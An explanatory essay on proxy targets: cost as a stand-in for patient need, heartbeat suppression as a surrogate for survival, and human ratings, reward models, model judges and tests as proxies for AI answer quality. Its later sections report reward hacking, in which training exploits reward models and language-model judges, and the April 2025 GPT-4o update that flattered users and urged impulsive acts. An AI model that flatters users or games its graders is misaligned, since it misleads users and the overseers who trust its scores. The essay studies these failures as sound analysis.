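Hospitals have diagnoses, prescriptions, blood tests and bills for nearly everyone they treat, whereas a judge never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved. But these records don't directly show how much care a patient needs, and they don't show how long a patient who starts a new drug today will live. Hospitals and doctors have used spending as a proxy for need and test results as a proxy for survival, with serious consequences.

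### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so places are scarce.

Ideally, the places would go to the patients who would benefit most. But, as with the phone company's discounts, nobody can observe the difference the programme makes to any one person, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. This assumption can fail, since someone in the last weeks of a terminal illness may need a great deal of care but gain little from better-coordinated appointments. Still, Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that, for proxy targets in general, a score can be wrong about the benefit and still select the right people.

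Need also cannot be observed directly. Two patients may both have diabetes and heart failure, but one manages well at home while the other is a week away from an emergency admission. Spending is much easier to measure because insurance claims record it for every patient, and sicker people generally cost more. Predicting costs was also normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

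*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital. The researchers had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 per cent.

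To test the score, the researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of conditions treats mild and severe illness alike, so the researchers also looked at test results. Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score.

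Yet the algorithm predicted costs well. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only whether Black and white patients with the same score had similar future costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients, so even an accurate forecast of costs would understate their needs. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

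*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a commentary on this and similar cases, argues that cost would have passed a conventional check of construct validity as a measure of how much care people use. That is probably right, but the hospital wanted to measure need. A check against need would compare cost with other signs of illness separately for each group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

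### What changed when the target changed

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cut-off. In a simulation, the researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group to 46.5 per cent, the study's best-known figure.

This shows how unequal the score was, but it is a poor forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The swaps used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, and no algorithm could have that information in advance. They also never gave a place to a sick white patient below the cut-off. The figure is the share of selected patients who are Black, which is easy to misread as the share of Black patients who get help.

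Obermeyer and colleagues got a more realistic estimate from another experiment, in which they trained three new models that differed only in their targets. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest. The middle columns show how much of the whole population's costs and illness those patients accounted for.

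| Target | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic conditions | Selected patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Models trained on the three targets look similar by common measures of accuracy. In each of the middle columns, the best and worst models differ by less than 5 percentage points, so a developer could have defended any of the targets. But the share of Black patients almost doubles from the first row to the last, so the targets lead to very different decisions.

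How similar the models look depends on the measure used to compare them. The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions have 14.8 per cent of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5 per cent for the model trained on total cost, which is about 40 per cent more illness for the same number of places. A hospital that cared mainly about illness would have had good reason to reject total cost even without any data on race. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies might disagree, because the total cost model captures slightly more avoidable cost, so the choice of target still depends on what the programme is for.

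Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the score, but their review did little to make up for a badly chosen target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9 per cent, and those patients would have had almost twice as much chronic illness as the ones who enrolled. The doctors may have had reasons that the records don't show, such as knowing who would accept help, and administrative rules also affected enrolment.

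The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training method, so the improvement came from the target alone.

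Giving the original model more information might not have helped. Suppose patients who live far from a clinic are slightly sicker than others but spend less because they go less often. A model trained to predict spending will give them lower scores if distance is one of its inputs. Leaving distance out would improve the ranking by need, even though it would make the spending forecasts less accurate. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the care-management case to study which inputs to include when the target is biased.

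Even a programme that helps patients can distort the records that developers use to train the next model. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling in a programme can raise a patient's medical costs while improving their health. A model retrained on those costs could then rate the patients who benefited most as needier than before.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that uses small samples to spot a biased target before developers train a full model. Its test compared the same three targets using data from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. The method requires someone to have already thought of a better target and recorded it.

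### How many places depend on the choice

A hospital that considers all three targets reasonable may want to know how many patients the choice between them would affect. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to count these patients when the number of places is fixed.

The researchers start with a separate model for each target, put the models' predictions on a common scale, and combine them into a weighted average. Giving one target all the weight is the same as using it alone. For each patient, they then find the highest and lowest rank that any set of weights could produce. If the highest rank would earn a place and the lowest wouldn't, the decision about that patient depends on the weights.

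Here is an invented example with four patients, two places and two targets.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted illness | Gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 2.0 | 1.5 | Always |
| Jo | 1.0 | 0.2 | If illness has a weight below 0.43 |
| Kim | 0.4 | 1.0 | If illness has a weight above 0.43 |
| Lee | −0.5 | −0.3 | Never |

If w is the weight on illness, Jo's combined score is 1.0 − 0.8w and Kim's is 0.4 + 0.6w, so they are equal when w is about 0.43. The choice of target therefore determines whether Jo or Kim gets the second place, but it makes no difference to Ivo or Lee. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call the share of patients whose selection depends on this choice the multi-target ambiguity, which here is 50 per cent. Nobody could try every set of weights with thousands of patients and three targets, so the researchers use an optimisation method that finds each patient's best and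 worst rank directly.

They applied this to artificial data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which closely resembles the hospital's records. Across the three targets, decisions about nearly 5 per cent of patients depended on the weights. That would be more patients than a programme with room for 3 per cent could take.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also kept the target fixed and compared all the linear models that predicted it almost as well as the best one. Switching between these models could change the decision for slightly more than 2 per cent of patients when the target was total cost, and slightly more than 1 per cent when it was chronic conditions. They conclude that the choice of target matters considerably more than the choice among good models. That is plausible, but the figures aren't strictly comparable. As the paper defines them, the two lower figures are shares of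 the selected patients, while the 5 per cent is a share of all patients.

Many decisions didn't depend on the target. When the researchers selected the top 10 per cent of patients, more than half of the places went to the same people whatever the weights. A hospital could admit those patients first and debate targets only for the remaining places.

The researchers also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. These were 0.95 on chronic conditions, 0.05 on total cost and zero on avoidable cost, so the combined score was nearly the same as using chronic conditions alone.

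Agreement between targets doesn't prove that any of them is right. Someone who never sees a doctor has no bills, no hospital stays and no recorded diagnoses. All three models could rank that person near the bottom, and the method would count the decision as stable.

### Testing for an outcome the model should not predict

Coston's test, from January 2026, is another way to check the choice of target. The user names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the goal, and an impermissible outcome, which the model should predict less well.

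The test uses the same score to predict several outcomes, so it first uses separate data to convert the score into a probability of each one. It then calculates the loss for each person and outcome, and ranks each person's outcomes from best to worst predicted. If the impermissible outcome ranks low more consistently than chance would explain, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be flawed or the sample may be too small.

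Coston tried this test on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46 per cent of students and the best-predicted for 2 per cent. It didn't pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of students. A version of the model trained to hide information about race didn't pass either.

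The result for race needs some caution. Converting scores into probabilities is meant to make outcomes with different base rates comparable, but it doesn't fully do so. If a score contained no information, the best prediction for every student would be the average. In these data, 93 per cent of students were white, and giving everyone a 0.93 probability of being white produces an average logarithmic loss of 0.25. About half had above-median grades, and giving everyone a 0.5 probability of that produces a loss of 0.69. A useless score would therefore seem to predict race much better than grades.

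Coston also reports a measure that doesn't have this problem. A randomly chosen white student has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white student 89 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen student with above-median first-year grades has a higher score than one without them only 63 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence that the score is more closely related to race than to success, although the data set is missing some students, particularly non-white ones.

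With the COMPAS risk scores from Florida, the test couldn't establish that the tool predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. The result for race was also inconclusive, though it only just missed the passing threshold.

Coston didn't apply the test to patients, and testing for race might not have exposed the cost algorithm. Black patients' scores averaged the 52nd percentile and white patients' the 50th, so the score probably revealed little about race. The problem was that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A more useful test would treat spending as the impermissible outcome and illness as the permissible one, but only someone who already suspected that spending was the problem would think to run it.

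### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

The hospital could check its patients' health within a year. Researchers who want to know whether a drug prolongs life may have to wait much longer, and they need many patients if deaths are rare. So they often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for survival or another outcome that matters to patients.

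In the 1980s, doctors used such a surrogate for people who had survived a heart attack. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* quotes the philosopher Jeremy Howick's account of why drugs that suppress these beats were expected to save lives. Extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is often fatal. Survivors with frequent extra beats died more often, and several drugs suppressed the beats effectively.

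A small trial run in 1980, but not published until 1993, had already produced a warning sign. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that Cowley and colleagues gave a drug called lorcainide to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47 others. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for testing had severe arrhythmias (dangerous irregular heartbeats), compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the original 48 lorcainide patients had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug worked against arrhythmia and noted that they hadn't designed the trial to study survival.

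The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, set out to study survival. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between 6 days and 2 years earlier and had at least 6 extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, about three-quarters, went on to the randomised stage. The treatment had therefore already worked for everyone in the comparison, as judged by the proxy of suppressing extra beats.

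Half of these patients continued with a drug and half got a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Most of the deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

The extra deaths would have been hard for an ordinary doctor to notice. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90 per cent with the drugs and 95 per cent with placebo. A doctor who treated 20 such patients would expect two deaths in a year instead of one, while the heart tracings of nearly all the others looked better than before.

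The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 but continued with another drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia, who seemed to have more to gain. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, they had to stop this trial early too, because more patients died on the drug.

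*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the warning against flecainide after a heart attack is justified, but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to other heart conditions the trial never studied. A surrogate that fails in one group of patients may still be useful in another. Similarly, a test that misleads parents about one set of schools may rank another set correctly.

### When a surrogate is enough

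In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. If a trial shows that a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should follow that the treatment has no effect on the true outcome, and the reverse should hold as well. He also gave a criterion for checking this. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and it must capture the treatment's entire effect on that outcome. In symbols,

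P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the patient's chance of survival.

The following invented trial shows why a correlation with survival isn't enough. Each group has 1,000 patients.

| Group | Frequent extra beats | Few extra beats | Total deaths |
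|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 800 patients, 10% die | 200 patients, 4% die | 88 |
| Drug A | 200 patients, 10% die | 800 patients, 4% die | 52 |
| Drug B | 200 patients, 16% die | 800 patients, 12% die | 128 |

Both drugs reduce the number of patients with frequent extra beats from 800 to 200. In all three groups, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die than those with many. But Drug A prevents 36 deaths and Drug B causes 40. Drug A satisfies Prentice's criterion, because patients with the same frequency of extra beats have the same chance of dying with or without it. Drug B doesn't, because it also harms patients in a way that the frequency of extra beats doesn't measure.

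Encainide and flecainide must have failed the criterion in a similar way. If fewer extra beats meant a lower risk of death, and the drugs affected that risk only through the extra beats, suppressing those beats couldn't have increased deaths.

Prentice's criterion is hard to apply because researchers can check it only if they know who died, and by then they no longer need a surrogate for that drug. To use the surrogate for the next drug, they have to assume that it works the same way for that drug too. That assumption is easier to defend for blood pressure, because several kinds of drug that lower blood pressure by different means have also reduced strokes in trials.

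Even with data on deaths, the comparison can mislead. Randomisation makes the whole drug group similar to the whole placebo group, but the patients with few extra beats in each group may still differ. With Drug A, most of the 800 patients with few extra beats would have had frequent ones on placebo. If their hearts were more badly damaged to begin with, they might die more often than the 200 placebo patients with few extra beats. The drug would then seem to fail the criterion even if all it did was suppress extra beats.

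### Combining several early outcomes

One early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, but several together may capture more. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang use this idea to estimate long-term effects without waiting for them.

Their method needs two datasets. One covers people whose early and long-term outcomes are both known, and researchers use it to build a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the early ones. The other comes from an experiment with only early outcomes so far. The researchers apply the formula to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

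Suppose a city wants to know how a job-training programme affects the share of time people spend in work over nine years. Older records show that this share is typically 0.10, plus 0.20 if the person had a job after six months and another 0.40 if they had one after 18 months. In the experiment, 50 per cent of trainees and 30 per cent of the control group have jobs after six months. After 18 months, the figures are 45 and 40 per cent. The index is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.38 for the trainees and 0.32 for the control group, so the estimated long-term effect is 6 percentage points. Using only the 20-point gap in employment after six months would have led the city to expect far too large an effect.

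The method's two main assumptions are that the early outcomes together satisfy Prentice's criterion and that the link between early and long-term outcomes is the same in both datasets. Athey and colleagues also show how to bound the error if the first assumption is only roughly true.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian experiment that randomly assigned welfare recipients to a programme of job-search help, education and training. Researchers had followed these people for nine years, so the team could compare the index with their actual employment. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years from just the first year and a half of employment data, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller than that of a direct comparison. The estimate is more precise because it leaves out much of the random variation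 in people's later careers.

This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because early employment is part of the nine-year average and closely related to the rest of it. Extra heartbeats, by contrast, are quite different from death. Adding more measurements helps only if at least one of them detects the harm. An index built entirely from heart tracings of untreated patients would have wrongly predicted that encainide saved lives.

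The same Californian experiment also shows how the index could go wrong. Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Jacob Klerman (2006) compared the parts of the programme that pushed people to find work quickly with those that taught them new skills. Quick job search had better results at first, but education and training helped people more in the long run. Someone who spends the first year in a classroom may have the same poor employment record as someone who can't find work, but much better prospects. An index based on early employment would give both people the same score, and could lead a city to cut education and training.

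## AI assistants: human ratings, reward models and tests

Developers want AI assistants to be helpful and honest, but they have no later record of whether an answer was good, unlike drug researchers, who eventually learn which patients survived. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a job, for example, may never learn if the advice was sound. Because training requires a score for every answer, developers have to score a quality they can't measure directly.

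That quality is hard to write down as a formula. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. The right answer depends on the child's weight, what the child has already taken and how ill the child seems. A formula could reward accurate facts, short sentences and a friendly tone, but a reply could have all of these and still fail to mention that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol. A rule about cold remedies would fix that omission but wouldn't help with the next question, which might be about a tax return. The general reason, according to Maier and colleagues, is that human preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many unusual cases unstated.

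People and cultures interpret even widely shared values, such as truthfulness, differently. A single person's choices are often inconsistent too, so there may be no stable ranking of answers for a formula to describe. Having many users makes the problem worse. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all of them.

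Still, people can often recognise a better answer without being able to define one. Most parents who saw two replies side by side would prefer the one that asked for the child's weight. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability.

### From a good answer to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters' choices are used in place of a direct measure of answer quality, and the reward model's scores are used in place of further raters' choices, because each is easier to obtain than what it replaces.

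| What developers want | What they use instead | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer | A rater's preference | Errors the rater can't see, and effects that appear later |
| A rater's preference | The reward model's score | Disagreement between raters, and their reasons |
| A high score for good reasons | Whatever behaviour raises the score | Quality in answers unlike any that raters compared |

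Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the standard formula for turning choices into scores, known as the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A scores 1 point more, and to 95 per cent if A scores 3 points more. Developers adjust the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices raters really made, using the same kind of logarithmic loss as the spam filter.

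Only the difference between the scores matters in this formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A reward model can therefore learn which of two bad answers is less bad without learning that both are bad.

The formula also assumes that one scale of quality fits everyone. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a short answer and 40 per cent a long one, the short answer scores about 0.4 points more. An assistant that maximises the score will then write short answers for everybody, as if the other 40 per cent had made mistakes. Some patterns of preference don't fit on any scale. If three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score, although every rater has a clear favourite.

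Those losses occur between the raters and the reward model. Even before that, a rater may choose an answer that only looks right, like the evaluators who thought the simulated claw had grasped the ball. A rater with two minutes and no reference book may prefer a confident reply with an invented statistic to a hesitant reply with a correct one.

### What happens when training pushes on a reward model

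Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what is lost when an assistant learns to earn high scores. Using human raters would have meant paying them to judge huge numbers of answers at every stage of training, so the three OpenAI researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in their place.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then selected answers that scored well on a proxy, or trained a model to produce them, and scored those answers with the gold model.

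They applied this pressure through reinforcement learning and through best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the assistant from its starting point. It is zero if the assistant gives each possible answer as often as before, and it grows as those frequencies move away from their original values. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

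Writing d for the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement over the original assistant, α is how much the pressure helps at first, and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve below uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
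|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gold score peaks where the slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, which here means choosing from about 43 answers. With more answers to choose from, the selected answer's proxy score keeps rising while its gold score falls. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls, peaking at ln d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimisation.

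The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 answers well. This is much better evidence than a curve that fits data the researchers have already seen.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers with high proxy scores will then be partly good and partly lucky, but the gold score will still rise, on average, by half as much as the proxy score.

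A decline occurs only if the relationship between the two scores changes as the answers change. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer of two answers is usually better in the raters' comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and the rule fails for them. OpenAI had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

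Larger proxies delayed the decline. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A larger assistant gained less from the process, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original assistant. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original, but in these experiments the penalty worked like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

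The experiment leaves out the gap between which answers are good and which ones raters prefer, because it treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Later work on the rise and fall

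Some newer methods train the assistant directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model, but those choices are still a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether these methods avoid the decline in quality, as judged by GPT-4. The curve that describes the decline in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, and correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the decline can begin before training has gone through the data once.

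Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the amount of rating data affects the peak, and Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The argument assumes that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. The best of N random answers is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average when N is large, so each further improvement takes many more answers. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so using them can't do better than picking the best of those 2M. Picking the best of N answers also uses about ln N of the permitted divergence. Improvement therefore stops when either the data or the permitted divergence runs out.

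More data therefore helps very slowly. √(ln M) rises by only about 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested. The formula also suggests that a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can allow about 2.3 more units of divergence, and that going further risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained about 95 per cent or more of the variation in the peak score. But when they added realistic noise to the choices, a formula based on ln M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. Their setup is also still far from real practice, because they used no human raters and selected or reweighted an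 assistant's answers without training it further.

Developers can delay the decline by collecting fresh ratings of the assistant's latest answers and retraining the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same total distance over k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. According to the 2026 survey, Wolf and colleagues also found that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists other remedies, such as estimating how uncertain each score is and merging several models.

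*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the studies behind these curves use different tasks, evaluators and measures, so they are better evidence that systems fail in similar ways than that a single formula fits them all. A developer still can't calculate in advance where a real assistant's quality will peak. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore advises checking the finished system with new human judgements, safety tests and questions chosen to expose its weaknesses, however high its reward-model score.

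### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

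Giving a useful signal more weight can make training favour flattery. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply gets 0.8 from the primary signal and a flattering one gets 0.6, while a second signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

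OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

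The user trial gave poor protection because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on all of these. The coeliac model's accuracy figure had the same weakness. The unease of OpenAI's expert testers was a different kind of evidence, but it was not quantified. The company now calls the launch "the wrong call" and says it will block future releases based on such judgements even when the figures look good.

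Users' thumbs-up clicks also came too early to reflect the long-term effects of an answer. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user might click thumbs-up when ChatGPT praises their bad business plan, then lose their savings on it a year later.

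*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes the view of Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. He may be right, but this episode can't establish it, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and gave no results for the same update without the thumbs signal. The case for testing a model on something other than the signal it learned from is much stronger.

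This failure also differs from the one Gao and colleagues measured. Many users did like the flattering answers, so even a reward model that predicted their clicks perfectly would have encouraged flattery, and a larger reward model or more click data would not have helped.

### Answers that a program can check

One response to these problems is to reward only what a program can verify. For a maths problem with a known solution, the program compares the assistant's final answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs the assistant's code and checks the results. Flattery doesn't increase the reward, and each check takes so little computation that a developer can repeat it millions of times.

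These checks can still reject a correct answer, as when a crude program is given "1/2" and the listed answer is "0.5", or accept a correct number reached through faulty reasoning. Their main limitation is that most requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no answer key, so nobody can write a program to verify the response.

Where a checker exists, it has a clear advantage over asking another language model to judge an answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studied answers to GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and concludes that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge maths answers without worked examples. The answers that exploited the judge were ordinary wrong solutions, with no special trick. Anyone with an answer key can catch a judge that approves such solutions, but there is no answer key for a question such as whether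 to leave a job.

### Rubrics graded by a model

For open-ended questions, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, and have a language model grade every answer against it. A rubric for the paracetamol question might give 4 points for asking about the child's weight, 4 for warning about other medicines and 2 for explaining when to call a doctor.

A rubric has an advantage over a reward model trained on raters' choices because anyone can read it and object that, for example, a warning should count for more. A reward model's priorities are spread across millions of parameters. With a rubric, people can at least have the open disagreement about values that Jacobs and Wallach want.

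But a reply that meets all three criteria and then recommends twice the safe dose would score 10 out of 10, because no criterion covers the dose. This makes the rubric a subset proxy. The developer can add the missing criterion, but the grading model then needs the correct safe dose to apply it.

The grader can also fail on criteria in the rubric. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 paper by Wahi on language models as judges, which used 47 contract-analysis cases. Exploiting the judge raised the pass rate from a clean baseline of 68.1 per cent to 100 per cent, without a matching improvement in the work. One problem was that answers imitated the judge's phrasing.

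Researchers can check a grader by comparing it with people, but this is expensive, so they may use a model for part of the check. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a code-quality benchmark with 54 labelled directories. People labelled 15 of them, and a model calibrated against human judgements labelled the other 39. A grader could therefore agree closely with the labels without agreeing as closely with people. The paper also cautions against concluding that better rubrics generally don't help. Wahi's result shows how badly one judge can fail under pressure, but not how often a carefully tested rubric would fail.

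### Tests that reject working code

Checkable rewards should work best in programming, because a computer can run the code and test the result. Developers use tests both to train models and to compare them, and the comparisons have received unusually close scrutiny.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard way to compare models, contains 500 real problems that users reported in 12 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch, that fixes the problem. The patch must pass all of the benchmark's tests, which the model can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that everything else still works.

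OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experienced engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and removing the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

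In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, a name the description didn't mention. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description reported a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three. The remaining 7 had other flaws.

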